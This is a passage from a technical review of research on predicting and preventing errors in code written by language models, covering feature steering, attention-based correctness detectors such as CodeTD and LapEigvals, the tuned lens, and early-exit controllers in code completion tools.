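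To predict correctness, Tahimic and Cheng chose features whose average strength differed most reliably between right and wrong programs. To try to change correctness by intervening on the model, they chose features that were active much more often in one group than in the other. The two searches produced different features, and the interventions used only the second kind, so they never tested whether the feature that best signalled errors also caused them.

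That feature is also a weaker detector of wrong programs than its F1 score of 0.821 suggests. The model failed about 70% of the problems, so flagging every program as wrong would score about 0.824. The feature's ROC-AUC was only about 60%.

Adding the feature linked to correct programs fixed 4.04% of incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of correct ones. With 29.9% of programs correct at the start, this would lower the pass rate to about 28.3%. Tahimic and Cheng propose adding the feature only when the detector predicts an error, but with a detector that flags nearly everything, this would still break almost as many correct programs.

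Another experiment altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write a chosen feature into its hidden states. Removing the feature linked to correct programs broke 83.6% of working programs, compared with 19.0% for a control feature unrelated to correctness. After the first removal, the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, so it seems to need this feature to produce code. Removing the feature linked to wrong programs corrected 2.2% of failures, compared with 5.5% for the control. If that feature caused errors, removing it should have corrected more failures than removing the control.

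Tahimic and Cheng found that adding the feature linked to correct programs raised attention to the test cases in the prompt by 14.6 percentage points, and they conclude that success depends on attending to tests. But the same intervention broke more programs than it repaired. In Tian and Zhang's experiments, strengthening the test cases along with the description gave a slightly smaller gain than strengthening the description alone.

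He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, traced how features influence one another. For each line of code written by a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, they built an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features, input tokens and possible outputs, and the links show how much each node adds to later ones. Graphs for right and wrong lines differed in measures such as the number of active features, and a classifier used these differences to predict correctness. GPT-4o had labelled each line as right or wrong, so the classifier learned to predict those labels rather than test results.

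He and colleagues report that they could also correct faulty code by changing particular nodes, which is better evidence of causation than the classifier's success. But this evidence concerns only features in the feed-forward layers. The graphs treat attention weights as fixed, so they can show which features passed on an error but not whether a head caused it by attending to the wrong token.

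## Can attention show whether a whole generated program works?

Classifiers based on attention can often tell working programs from failing ones, with ROC-AUC scores around 80% on common benchmarks. Part of that performance probably comes from recognising hard problems, and the score drops considerably on a new benchmark. In these experiments, a model writes a complete program from a task description, and the program counts as correct if it passes its tests. The classifier is applied after the program is finished, so its input includes a row of attention weights for every token the model wrote.

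The methods come from research on hallucinations in ordinary text, meaning statements that the source text or the facts do not support. A common assumption is that a model is more likely to make mistakes when it draws mainly on its own earlier output and little on the prompt.

### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, turned this assumption into a simple measure. For each head and each new token, they calculated the lookback ratio

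A(prompt) / (A(prompt) + A(new))

where A(prompt) is the average attention weight on a prompt token and A(new) is the average weight on a token that the model has already written. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a prompt of 100 tokens and 20% to the 20 tokens written so far. The averages are 0.008 and 0.010, so the ratio is 0.44. With the two shares swapped, it would be about 0.05. A low ratio suggests a hallucination, as *LEMON* (2026) explains in applying the same measure.

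A linear classifier combines the ratios from all heads. Chuang and colleagues tested it on answers and news summaries by Llama-2-7B-Chat, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported passages. When given the boundaries of the passages, the classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 91.2% for answers and 88.8% for summaries. A classifier trained on one task scored 82% to 85% on the other. When it instead classified every stretch of eight tokens, which is closer to real use, its score on the other task fell to about 66%.

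The ratio can't distinguish a head that attends to the prompt from an idle one. The first token is part of the prompt, so null attention counts as attention to the prompt. In the example above, a head with 95% of its attention on the first token and the rest on new tokens would have a ratio of 0.79.

Code poses a further problem because later lines of a program often depend on earlier ones. To write `return total`, for example, a model has to attend to the lines that compute `total`. Voronkova and colleagues did not include the lookback ratio in their comparison of detectors for code.

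### Spectral features

Spectral features don't use the boundary between the prompt and the answer. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) treated an attention map A as a network of tokens and computed its Laplacian, D − A, a standard tool for finding bottlenecks in networks. D is zero except on the diagonal, where the entry for each token is the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens.

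The features are the eigenvalues of the Laplacian. Causal masking makes every entry above the Laplacian's diagonal zero, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, which makes them easy to compute. Each one is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself.

In the small map for `return a +` from the first section, `return` receives weights of 1.00, 0.27 and 0.24, which average 0.50. Subtracting the 1.00 it gives itself leaves an eigenvalue of −0.50. For `a`, the average of 0.73 and 0.67 is 0.70, and subtracting 0.73 leaves −0.03. The last token's eigenvalue is always 0 because no other token can attend to it.

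The method, LapEigvals, takes the largest eigenvalues from every head and feeds them to a linear classifier. Two simpler variants use the attention map itself. AttnEigvals takes the map's eigenvalues, which are the tokens' attention to themselves (1.00, 0.73 and 0.09 in the example), and AttnLogDet adds the logarithms of these eigenvalues to get one number per head. LapEigvals had ROC-AUC scores between 79.1% and 88.9% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to six sets of questions.

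A token with a large Laplacian eigenvalue receives much more attention than it gives itself, which is typical of an attention sink. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector from the average attention that the strongest sinks receive. It scored 89.0% on one set of questions, compared with 87.8% for LapEigvals and 87.9% for lookback ratios. The strongest sink, usually the start marker, already gave a strong signal. Null attention may therefore be more useful than Kuo's averages for CodeGPT suggested, at least for text and when a classifier can weigh each head separately. The researchers stress that the link is a correlation and leave the question of whether sinks cause hallucinations to later work.

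### The attention map as a graph

Voronkova and colleagues designed their detector, CodeTD, for programs. It resembles TOHA, an earlier detector for text that Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues described in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025). Both treat an attention map as a graph in which every token is a point and every pair of tokens has a link. The length of each link is 1 minus the attention weight, so tokens with strong attention between them are close together.

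The main measure, MTD₀, describes how easily the generated tokens attach to the prompt. The prompt tokens start as one connected group, and each generated token starts as its own group. The method then adds the remaining links from shortest to longest. A link's length counts towards the total only if it joins two separate groups.

The table shows invented attention weights for two programs, one with strong links to the prompt and one with weak links. Each example has two prompt tokens, P1 and P2, and two generated tokens, G1 and G2. Link lengths are in brackets.

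| Link | Strong links to the prompt | Weak links to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| G1 to P1 | 0.70 (0.30) | 0.10 (0.90) |
| G1 to P2 | 0.10 (0.90) | 0.10 (0.90) |
| G2 to P1 | 0.10 (0.90) | 0.05 (0.95) |
| G2 to P2 | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.05 (0.95) |
| G2 to G1 | 0.20 (0.80) | 0.70 (0.30) |

In the strong case, the link of length 0.30 attaches G1 to the prompt and the link of length 0.40 attaches G2. This connects all four tokens, so MTD₀ is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. In the weak case, the shortest link, of length 0.30, joins G2 to G1, and a link of length 0.90 then attaches the pair to the prompt, so MTD₀ is 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.20. Dividing by the number of generated tokens, two, gives 0.35 for the strong case and 0.60 for the weak case.

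A high value therefore means that the program is detached from the prompt. Bazarova and colleagues proved that the measure equals the total length of the shortest set of links connecting every generated token to the prompt, directly or through other tokens, and this length also increases as the program becomes more detached. Voronkova and colleagues interpret high values correctly in an appendix, but in their main description of the method they mistakenly give low values as the sign of detachment. The error does not affect their results, because the classifier learns from the data which values are associated with failure.

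The measure tests attention to the prompt only indirectly. In a 100-token program where the first token has a link of length 0.90 to the prompt and each of the others gives 90% of its attention to the token before it, MTD₀ is 0.90 + 99 × 0.10 = 10.8, or about 0.11 per token. This is much lower than in the strong case above, although the program barely draws on the prompt. An idle head scores even lower. If every generated token gives 95% of its attention to the first token of the prompt, each adds only 0.05.

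A second measure, MTD₁, adds up how long all the loops last. In the strong case, the link between G1 and G2 completes a loop through P1, G1, G2 and P2 at length 0.80. The diagonal links fill the loop in with triangles at length 0.90, so it lasts for 0.10. Voronkova and colleagues expect loops to last longer in wrong programs, whose tokens are only loosely tied to the prompt. But in one CodeLlama head they show as an example, the correct programs had more loops, and the loops lasted longer.

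CodeTD computes six numbers per attention head. Four are MTD₀ and MTD₁, each computed in both directions, once with the prompt tokens connected at the start and once with the program tokens connected. The other two are the average attention from a token to itself, one for prompt tokens and one for program tokens. For CodeLlama-7B, which has 1,024 heads, that gives 6,144 features. CodeTD feeds them to XGBoost, which works much like the CatBoost model in the StarCoder2 study.

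### Scores on three benchmarks

Voronkova and colleagues tested five code models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on HumanEval, MBPP and BigCodeBench, a harder Python benchmark that requires many library functions. The models wrote 25 programs for each HumanEval problem, five for each MBPP problem and one for each BigCodeBench problem, choosing tokens with some randomness. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation and kept all programs for a problem in the same fold.

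On the two easier benchmarks, LapEigvals was always the closest competitor. The table gives ROC-AUC in percent.

| Model | HumanEval, LapEigvals | HumanEval, CodeTD | MBPP, LapEigvals | MBPP, CodeTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 81.7 | 86.4 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 80.6 | 82.5 | 79.3 | 81.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 83.3 | 85.6 | 79.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 78.4 | 81.6 | 76.8 | 80.9 |
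| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 76.7 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 80.7 |

The simpler signals were much weaker. Program length scored between 52.2% and 60.1% on HumanEval. Mean log probability, the average logarithm of the program's token probabilities, scored between 60.0% and 61.9% on MBPP. On HumanEval, it scored 69.4% for StarCoder2 and 61.4% for Qwen.

On BigCodeBench, CodeTD's lead was smaller and it did not always come first:

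| Model | Program length | Mean log probability | AttnLogDet | AttnEigvals | LapEigvals | CodeTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 54.7 | 50.1 | 67.5 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 69.2 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 61.7 | 79.4 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 58.7 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 68.8 | 73.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.7 | 51.5 | 70.3 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 53.9 | 54.7 | 68.2 | 68.4 | 66.8 | 68.4 |

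LapEigvals beat CodeTD for StarCoder2, AttnLogDet was slightly ahead of it for Qwen, and AttnEigvals tied with it for Magicoder. Voronkova and colleagues report that CodeTD's advantage on BigCodeBench is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but they tested it only against LapEigvals. In the three models where that difference was significant for each model individually, both simpler spectral methods scored higher than LapEigvals. The evidence that CodeTD beats the best alternative on this benchmark is therefore weak.

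StarCoder2's high scores are probably due to only 5.9% of its programs being correct. Many of the failures may have been obvious, since even the mean log probability reached 79.4%.

The main tests used random sampling, but an editor tool may take the most probable token each time. On programs generated this way, CodeTD's scores on HumanEval ranged from 68.3% for Magicoder to 83.9% for DeepSeek-Coder. For CodeLlama, CodeTD scored 78.1%, lower than AttnEigvals at 81.1%. These figures are less precise because each of the 164 problems had only one program.

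CodeTD also did well on three larger models, with 32 to 34 billion parameters, scoring between 84.1% and 88.2% on HumanEval, compared with 67.0% to 72.9% for the mean log probability. TOHA, which uses only a few selected heads, scored between 70.6% and 78.1% on HumanEval for four of the smaller models, even with a trained classifier.

DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, did better than CodeTD just by reading the code. When the researchers asked it whether DeepSeek-Coder's MBPP programs were correct, its answers scored 89.9%, compared with 81.2% for CodeTD. A classifier that used both scored 93.2%, so attention seems to add some information. But R1 is about 100 times the size of the model whose programs it checked, so using it to check routine suggestions would take a lot of computation.

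### How much the graph adds

Voronkova and colleagues also trained classifiers on the two self-attention averages alone, leaving out everything that depends on the graph. For DeepSeek-Coder, this reduced the score from 86.4% to 84.2% on HumanEval and from 81.2% to 81.0% on MBPP. For StarCoder2 on HumanEval, it raised the score slightly, to 83.4%. Among the four 7-billion-parameter models in this test, Qwen lost the most, 4.4 points on MBPP. The classifiers trained on the two averages beat LapEigvals in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

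Most of CodeTD's performance on a familiar benchmark therefore doesn't depend on the links between program and prompt. How much tokens attend to themselves is nearly as informative, and nobody has a good explanation. The graph features help more when the training and test benchmarks differ. When the researchers trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval, these features raised the score for DeepSeek-Coder from 63.5% to 72.4%.

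Few of the features are necessary. XGBoost assigned nonzero importance to only about a quarter of them, and a new classifier trained on the top 5%, which would be about 300 features for CodeLlama, did about as well on MBPP. The discarded features may still carry a signal, as with the unused heads in StarCoder2.

A smaller set of heads would also make the method faster. CodeTD increased the average time for a HumanEval solution from 6.2 to 11.5 seconds when it used all heads. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes full attention maps as too large to be practical for long generated code.

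### Hard problems and wrong programs

Even when all the programs for a problem are in the same data split, a detector can score well without examining the programs, by learning what hard problems have in common.

Because of causal masking, the prompt's self-attention can't depend on anything the model writes later, so its average is identical for all 25 programs that a model writes for a HumanEval problem, whether they work or not. Yet in one CodeLlama head, this average alone had a ROC-AUC of 74.6% for predicting whether a program works. Some of that is probably luck, since the feature was among the best of thousands and there are only 164 problems. On MBPP, the same feature scored 63.1%.

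The results in other languages have a similar weakness. The researchers tested Java, Go, Rust and Lua with MultiPL-E, a benchmark that translates the HumanEval problems. CodeTD scored between 74.8% and 91.1%, and it matched or beat the spectral methods in 16 of 19 combinations of model and language. It fell furthest behind on CodeLlama's Java programs, where it scored 76.8% and AttnLogDet scored 85.2%.

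Voronkova and colleagues take the fact that some features predicted correctness in every language as evidence of a stable signal. But the problems are the same in every language, so a feature that tracks how hard a problem is would also appear stable. In StarCoder2, the prompt's self-attention in one head scored between 64.7% and 74.2% in all five languages on the HumanEval problems, but 50.7% on the Python problems of MBPP.

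Choosing among several programs for the same problem is a better test, because a feature they all share can't help tell them apart. For each problem, the researchers selected the program that CodeTD rated most likely to be correct. With DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, 56.7% of the selected programs worked, compared with 39.1% of programs chosen at random. The gains were 12 to 15 percentage points for StarCoder2, CodeLlama and Qwen, but only 1.8 for Magicoder. On MBPP, with five programs to choose from, the gains were 3.4 to 9.4 points.

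CodeTD must therefore detect something about the programs themselves. It is less clear whether it is the best way to choose a program, because the experiment compared it only with random choice. The experiment did not test selecting the program with the highest mean log probability, which would take almost no extra computation.

The signal CodeTD detects need not be specific to the model that wrote the program. The researchers also extracted attention features from other models as they read the finished programs. For StarCoder2's HumanEval programs, the ROC-AUC was 82.5% with StarCoder2's own attention and 91.7% with Magicoder's. Magicoder's attention also worked better than the original model's for programs by DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen. Magicoder solved more HumanEval problems than the other models, so its attention may respond more clearly to mistakes in the code. At least on this benchmark,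 the signal is better understood as a capable model's response to the finished program than as a measure of the original model's uncertainty while writing it.

Voronkova and colleagues also tried to show that reduced attention to the prompt causes errors. They hid half of the tokens in the middle of each HumanEval prompt, and the share of working programs fell from 25.9% to 15.0% for CodeLlama, while the share with valid syntax hardly changed. They attribute the failures to reduced attention, but hiding the tokens also removes information about the task, which could cause more failures by itself.

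### From one benchmark to another

CodeTD is much less accurate on a benchmark it wasn't trained on. The table compares its ROC-AUC (in percent) with that of the mean log probability, which needs no training.

| Model | HumanEval to MBPP, CodeTD | Log probability on MBPP | MBPP to HumanEval, CodeTD | Log probability on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 67.7 | 63.8 | 66.0 | 71.8 |
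| CodeLlama-7B | 69.5 | 57.7 | 80.3 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 69.9 | 62.7 | 72.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.9 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 64.7 |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 73.5 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 69.8 |

On average, CodeTD scored 11 points lower on MBPP and 15 points lower on HumanEval than when it was trained on the benchmark it was tested on. It still beat the mean log probability for every model on MBPP. On HumanEval, their averages were nearly equal (68.3% and 68.1%), but the mean log probability was clearly better for StarCoder2 and Magicoder. The spectral methods also lost accuracy, and CodeTD beat all of them in eight of the ten transfers.

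Voronkova and colleagues suggest that the prompt format is responsible. Their MBPP prompts contained a worked example and their HumanEval prompts did not, which changes how much text the model can attend to and where that text is. Differences between the problems could have the same effect if the classifier partly learns which problems are hard. Either way, real requests to a coding assistant vary far more than these two benchmarks, which both consist of short Python functions.

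Moving a trained detector to a different model is harder still, because each model has its own heads. Chuang and colleagues got around this for two Llama models by fitting a regression that predicts the smaller model's lookback ratios from the larger model's. A classifier trained on the smaller model then scored 73.5% to 78.2% across tasks on the larger one, compared with about 84% for a classifier trained on the larger model itself. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained LapEigvals on models from two families and applied it to a third, where it scored just under 50% on MBPP, no better than guessing.

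### Programs and single tokens

CodeTD's ROC-AUC scores can't be compared directly with the 55% to 70% accuracy of attention classifiers on single-token completions in Java, but a rough conversion is possible. If a detector's scores for right and wrong examples follow two bell curves of equal width, CodeTD's ROC-AUC of 82.5% on StarCoder2's HumanEval programs corresponds to an accuracy of about 75% on a balanced set, which is about five points above the best single-token result.

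Even after conversion, the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. The single-token labels come from exact match and the program labels from tests, and a program also provides the detector with more information. CodeTD averages over all the tokens of a finished program, including those written after the mistake, whereas a single-token detector must predict whether a token will be correct before it is generated. On BigCodeBench programs generated by DeepSeek-Coder, CodeTD scored 63.3% using only the first 100 generated tokens and about 69% using the whole program.

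Benchmarks also mix easy and hard problems, and telling them apart raises a detector's score. Difficulty varies less in the single-token experiments because each classifier handled only one kind of completion.

CodeTD's prediction applies to the whole program and does not identify the faulty line. This is enough to discard a bad program or choose between several, but a programmer who wants to repair the code still has to find the mistake.

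## At which layer does the right token appear, and can the model stop before a mistake?

In small models, the right token often appears long before the last layer. A classifier that reads the hidden state can stop some completions just before a wrong token, but it misses many others. Unlike CodeTD, it works while the model is still generating code, using the rough prediction already present in the middle layers.

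### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies a model's output layer to an earlier hidden state, skipping the layers in between. This can work because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so hidden states in the middle of the network often resemble those at the end.

In some models they don't. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. In two other models, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the token the model had last read. Their tuned lens first corrects the hidden state h with a matrix A and a vector b, learned separately for each layer:

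logit lens = output layer(h)

tuned lens = output layer(Ah + b)

Suppose hidden states contain only two numbers, and the output layer treats the first as the score for `b` and the second as the score for `a`. A middle layer produces (1, 3), so the logit lens predicts `a`. But if this layer stores the scores in the opposite order, the logit lens misreads them. A tuned lens whose matrix swaps the numbers gets (3, 1) and predicts `b`.

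A third method trains a new output layer, or head, for each middle layer. With hidden states of 1,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each head has 50 million weights, compared with one million for the matrix of a tuned lens.

The methods also have different training targets. Belrose and colleagues fitted A and b to match the final layer's probabilities, so training doesn't reward the tuned lens for finding a right answer that the model itself would miss. Sun and colleagues trained their heads on the actual next token in the code, so a head on layer 3 can be right when the final layer is wrong. A correct prediction from that head shows that the hidden state contained enough information to find the token, but not that the model was going to choose it.

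### Depth and accuracy in two small models

Two more bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology used the tuned lens to record the first layer that predicted each token correctly. In *A Cross-Lingual Evaluation of CodeGen's Performance in Code Completion*, Keeler (2023) studied a 20-layer model with 350 million parameters. To focus on more interesting tokens, Keeler removed those that occurred fewer than 10 or more than 10,000 times.

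| Language | Average depth of first correct prediction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 6.10 | 92.08 |
| Go | 5.67 | 91.96 |
| C++ | 5.97 | 90.23 |
| Python | 5.91 | 89.45 |
| Julia | 5.51 | 85.96 |
| Kotlin | 5.82 | 85.92 |

Depth correlated only weakly with accuracy, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Taken at face value, the positive correlation means the model was more accurate on tokens that appeared in later layers, the opposite of what one might expect.

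The calculation may explain this. Keeler added up the layers at which a token was first right and divided by its total number of occurrences. If that total includes occurrences that every layer got wrong, each failure lowers the average. For example, a token that is first right at layer 6 in nine of ten occurrences, and never right in the tenth, would have an average depth of 5.4. This could also make Julia's depth look low, since CodeGen was not trained on Julia and made more mistakes there.

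Keeler also found that tokens that first appeared at two early layers were more likely to be right in the final prediction than tokens that first appeared in the last eight layers, which fits the expected pattern better. However, a tool cannot use this depth as a warning, because calculating it requires knowing the right token. The tool could instead record the layer where the model's own final answer first appears, but Kuo's confident failures show that an early answer can still be wrong.

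*A Study on the Impact of Common Code Structures* (Popescu, 2023) compared tokens from common structures, such as `if` and `return`, with less common ones in CodeParrot, a 12-layer model. In Java, the common tokens first appeared at layer 3.53 on average and the others at layer 6.27. The gap was only about one layer in C++. Tokens in Python print statements mostly appeared at layer 5, while those in C++ print statements took six or seven layers, perhaps because C++ also uses the symbol `<<` for shifting bits.

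Depth measures how early the right token appears, not how often the model gets it right, so the Java result does not show nearly double the accuracy, although Popescu describes it that way. A token that always appears at layer 6 has perfect accuracy. The result is better evidence that frequent, predictable tokens need fewer layers. The bracket experiment by Miller and colleagues also supports this, since runs of three or four brackets ranked first at later layers than runs of two.

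### What follows a wrong token

Sun and colleagues tried to use the middle layers to save computation and prevent mistakes, in models that are tiny by today's standards. They first trained a head for each layer of a 12-layer GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Java, then found the shallowest layer that predicted each token correctly.

| Shallowest correct layer | Share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.4 |
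| 2 to 5 | 9.0 |
| 6 to 11 | 19.2 |
| 12 | 0.9 |
| None | 14.5 |

The published shares add up to 98%. The first layer probably does so well partly because the researchers, unlike Keeler, kept very common tokens. They calculated that a token needs 2.5 layers on average, so perfect decisions about when to stop would save about 80% of the computation.

This estimate must leave out most of the computation for tokens that no layer predicted correctly. If the model ran all 12 layers for those tokens, the average would be at least 3.7 layers, even if every other token needed only the fewest layers in its group. Some early successes are also luck, because 12 heads give 12 chances to guess a token.

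Sun and colleagues then let GPT-2 continue from its wrong tokens. Two PhD students with more than three years of Java experience judged 383 of these completions and 383 others that began at random places. They accepted a completion if it did the same thing as the next ten tokens of the original code. They accepted 4.2% of the completions that began with a wrong token and 46.7% of the others.

Part of this gap follows from the definition. A completion that starts with a different token from the original can pass only if it reaches the same result another way, as `return b + a` does for `return a + b`. The model also tends to make errors in difficult code, where it might have got the following tokens wrong anyway. The experiment shows that a programmer would rarely lose anything useful if the model stopped at a wrong token, but for these reasons it doesn't show that the wrong token causes the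 rest of the completion to fail.

### Stop, exit or continue

The researchers' controller is a linear classifier with a few thousand parameters. After each layer, it classifies the hidden state into one of three actions. "Exit" outputs the token that this layer's head predicts and skips the remaining layers. "Stop" ends the whole completion and shows the programmer only the tokens written so far. "Continue" runs the next layer.

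To train the classifier, Sun and colleagues labelled each hidden state by comparing the heads' predictions with the real next token:

- If this layer's head is right, the label is "exit".
- If this head and all deeper ones are wrong, the label is "stop".
- If this head is wrong but a deeper one is right, the label is "continue".

In this example, a four-layer model has read `return a +`, and the right token is `b`. The table shows three possible sets of predictions, with the label for each layer.

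| Layer | `b` appears late | `b` appears and is then lost | `b` never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a`, continue | `a`, continue | `a`, stop |
| 2 | `a`, continue | `b`, exit | `a`, stop |
| 3 | `b`, exit | `a`, stop | `a`, stop |
| 4 | `b`, exit | `a`, stop | `a`, stop |

In the middle column, exiting at layer 2 would give the right token, although the full model would write the wrong one.

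The table also shows why "stop" is harder to learn than "exit". The first layer predicts `a` in all three examples, but the label depends on what the deeper layers predict. The classifier has to distinguish cases where a deeper layer will predict the right token from cases where no layer will.

The classifier acts only if its confidence in "stop" or "exit" exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, its precision was 0.812 for "stop" and 0.944 for "exit", averaged over GPT-2 and a small CodeGen model in Java and Python. At 0.95, precision for "exit" rose to 0.959, but the classifier found only 26.9% of the possible exits. Its recall for "stop" was generally low. These tests used the natural mix of right and wrong tokens, so the precision figures should apply to ordinary code better than figures from a balanced set. However, the decision at each layer is counted separately, so one token can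 count several times.

Sun and colleagues also concluded that the classifier needs many layers before it can stop reliably, because the average number of layers hardly fell when "stop" was the only action allowed. That average is weak evidence, because each completion could stop only once and every other token used all the layers. In one Python test, GPT-2 stopped 47.3% of its completions and used 11.6 of its 12 layers on average. Even if every stop had come after the first layer, the average would still have been about 11.3.

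Exiting at an early layer also creates a problem, because later tokens need the keys and values of earlier tokens at every layer, and the skipped layers have not computed any. Sun and colleagues copied the hidden state from the exit layer to all the layers above it and computed the missing keys and values from the copy, which takes little compute but is inexact. *AdaDecode* (2025) avoids the approximation by computing the missing layers later, for several tokens in parallel, which saves time but does not reduce the computation.

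### Speed and quality

The next table gives the results for Java with both actions enabled. The researchers chose the three threshold settings based on how large a drop in ROUGE-L (similarity to the original code) they would accept.

| Model and setting | Relative speed | Completions stopped (%) | ROUGE-L | Accepted by annotators (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no controller | 1.00 | 0 | 0.732 | 46.7 |
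| GPT-2, cautious | 1.11 | 8.7 | 0.725 | 47.0 |
| GPT-2, medium | 1.42 | 24.9 | 0.674 | 47.2 |
| GPT-2, aggressive | 1.71 | 44.8 | 0.611 | 44.9 |
| CodeGen, no controller | 1.00 | 0 | 0.623 | 39.8 |
| CodeGen, cautious | 1.07 | 6.3 | 0.615 | 40.1 |
| CodeGen, medium | 1.24 | 23.7 | 0.588 | 44.1 |
| CodeGen, aggressive | 1.44 | 36.4 | 0.537 | 46.2 |

The paper also gives higher shares of stopped completions for GPT-2, up to 57.3%. The cautious setting made completion 11.2% faster and reduced ROUGE-L by 1.1% across both models and both languages.

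If the annotators again judged 383 completions per group, GPT-2's differences in acceptance rate could easily be due to chance, and CodeGen's rise from 39.8% to 46.2% would fall just short of statistical significance.

Shorter completions are also easier to accept, because a suggestion that stops after three right tokens contains no mistake. With the aggressive setting, CodeGen's average completion shrank from 8.6 tokens to 6.4. If accepted completions were of average length, the programmer would get about 3.0 accepted tokens per request instead of 3.4. That may still be worthwhile if the programmer spends less time reading and rejecting bad code.

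Sun and colleagues compared the controller only with the unmodified models. A simpler way to prevent mistakes would be to stop whenever the token's probability at the final layer is low. This might work just as well, although the model would still have to run every layer for that token.

### Early exit in newer models

*GREEN-CODE* (Ilager, Briem and Brandic, 2025) applied early exit to line completion with larger models, including Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. The whole model was fine-tuned so that its one output layer also works on middle layers. A small network takes the hidden state as input and outputs whether to exit or continue. With a strict threshold, Llama used 23% less energy on Java, while ROUGE-L fell from about 0.425 to 0.41. A loose threshold cut energy use by more than half, but ROUGE-L fell to about 0.29.

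These savings may not carry over to an editor, because the main experiments ran without caching. Language models normally cache the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them for each new one. The method also has no "stop" action. Training rewards the network for exiting at the first layer that agrees with the final layer, whether or not the final layer is right. The method can therefore reduce the computation spent on a wrong token, but it does not learn to prevent one.

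Exiting early may save less computation in newer models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) let models exit as soon as a middle layer's output was similar enough to the final layer's. A real system could not know this in advance. With an accuracy loss of up to about five percentage points, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.69% of its layers on a multiple-choice knowledge test and 2.13% on maths problems, while Llama 3 8B could skip only 0.18% and 0.04%.

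But this test applied the model's original output layer to the middle layers, as the logit lens does, so it may have missed predictions that a trained head would find. *AdaDecode* reports that the original output layer gives mostly low probabilities at middle layers, while trained heads give high probabilities for many tokens. The near-zero figures show that unmodified models cannot exit early, but not how much computation a newer code model could save with trained heads.

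Deciding whether to exit also takes computation. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that checking whether a layer has settled on a token usually means computing a score for the whole vocabulary. Sun and colleagues avoided most of this computation by classifying the hidden state directly. In *GREEN-CODE*, the decision network alone used 3% to 9% as much energy as the full model did on Python.

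### Hiding and shortening suggestions in editors

Editor companies already hide many suggestions, but the systems they have described rely mostly on other signals. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes two classifiers in JetBrains editors. One decides whether to request a completion, using information such as typing speed. The other decides whether to show the result, and also uses features of the completion itself. Both learn to predict whether the programmer will accept a suggestion, rather than whether it is correct.

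In live tests, adding the second classifier raised the share of shown suggestions that programmers accepted by 33% to 48%. The share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, though these decreases were not statistically significant. Sun and colleagues' controller similarly reduced bad suggestions, but also the amount of completed code.

De Moor and colleagues also tried a transformer that reads the surrounding code. At some settings, it could filter out more suggestions while losing the same amount of useful code, but it was too slow to run reliably on users' varied computers, and it raised privacy concerns. A linear classifier on hidden states that the completion model has already computed would add little delay, although the company would have to change the software that runs the model.

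A tool can also shorten a suggestion. In chat messages, *Chat-Ghosting* (2025) found that stopping when the next token became too uncertain gave better results than cutting every suggestion to a fixed length. It measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) describes a system that rewrites code instead of stopping. It checks each statement as the model writes it, and if a check fails without giving a usable location, the system returns to the statement with the most uncertain token.

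Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Guessing to Placeholding*, had models leave a blank for the programmer to fill in. A blank is worthwhile if the model's highest token probability is below

1 − (cost of filling a blank / cost of correcting a wrong guess)

If filling a blank takes one second and correcting a mistake takes four, the model should leave a blank when its guess is less than 75% likely to be correct. At 60%, correcting mistakes takes an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 seconds per guess, so a blank is faster. In practice, the researchers found no net benefit from any fixed cut-off on probability or entropy, because badly placed blanks cancelled out the gains from good ones. They instead trained models on programmers' edits to predict when to leave a blank.

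In a live test with 1.8 million interactions, the trained model reduced reading and editing time from 3.3 to 2.3 seconds per completion. The blanks may account for only part of this, because most of the improvement in a separate offline test came from learning what programmers wrote. Training a Qwen model on the same kind of edits without blanks lowered its estimated editing effort from 60.75 to 39.29, and including the blanks lowered it to 37.73.

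## What do hidden states reveal about the correctness of generated code?

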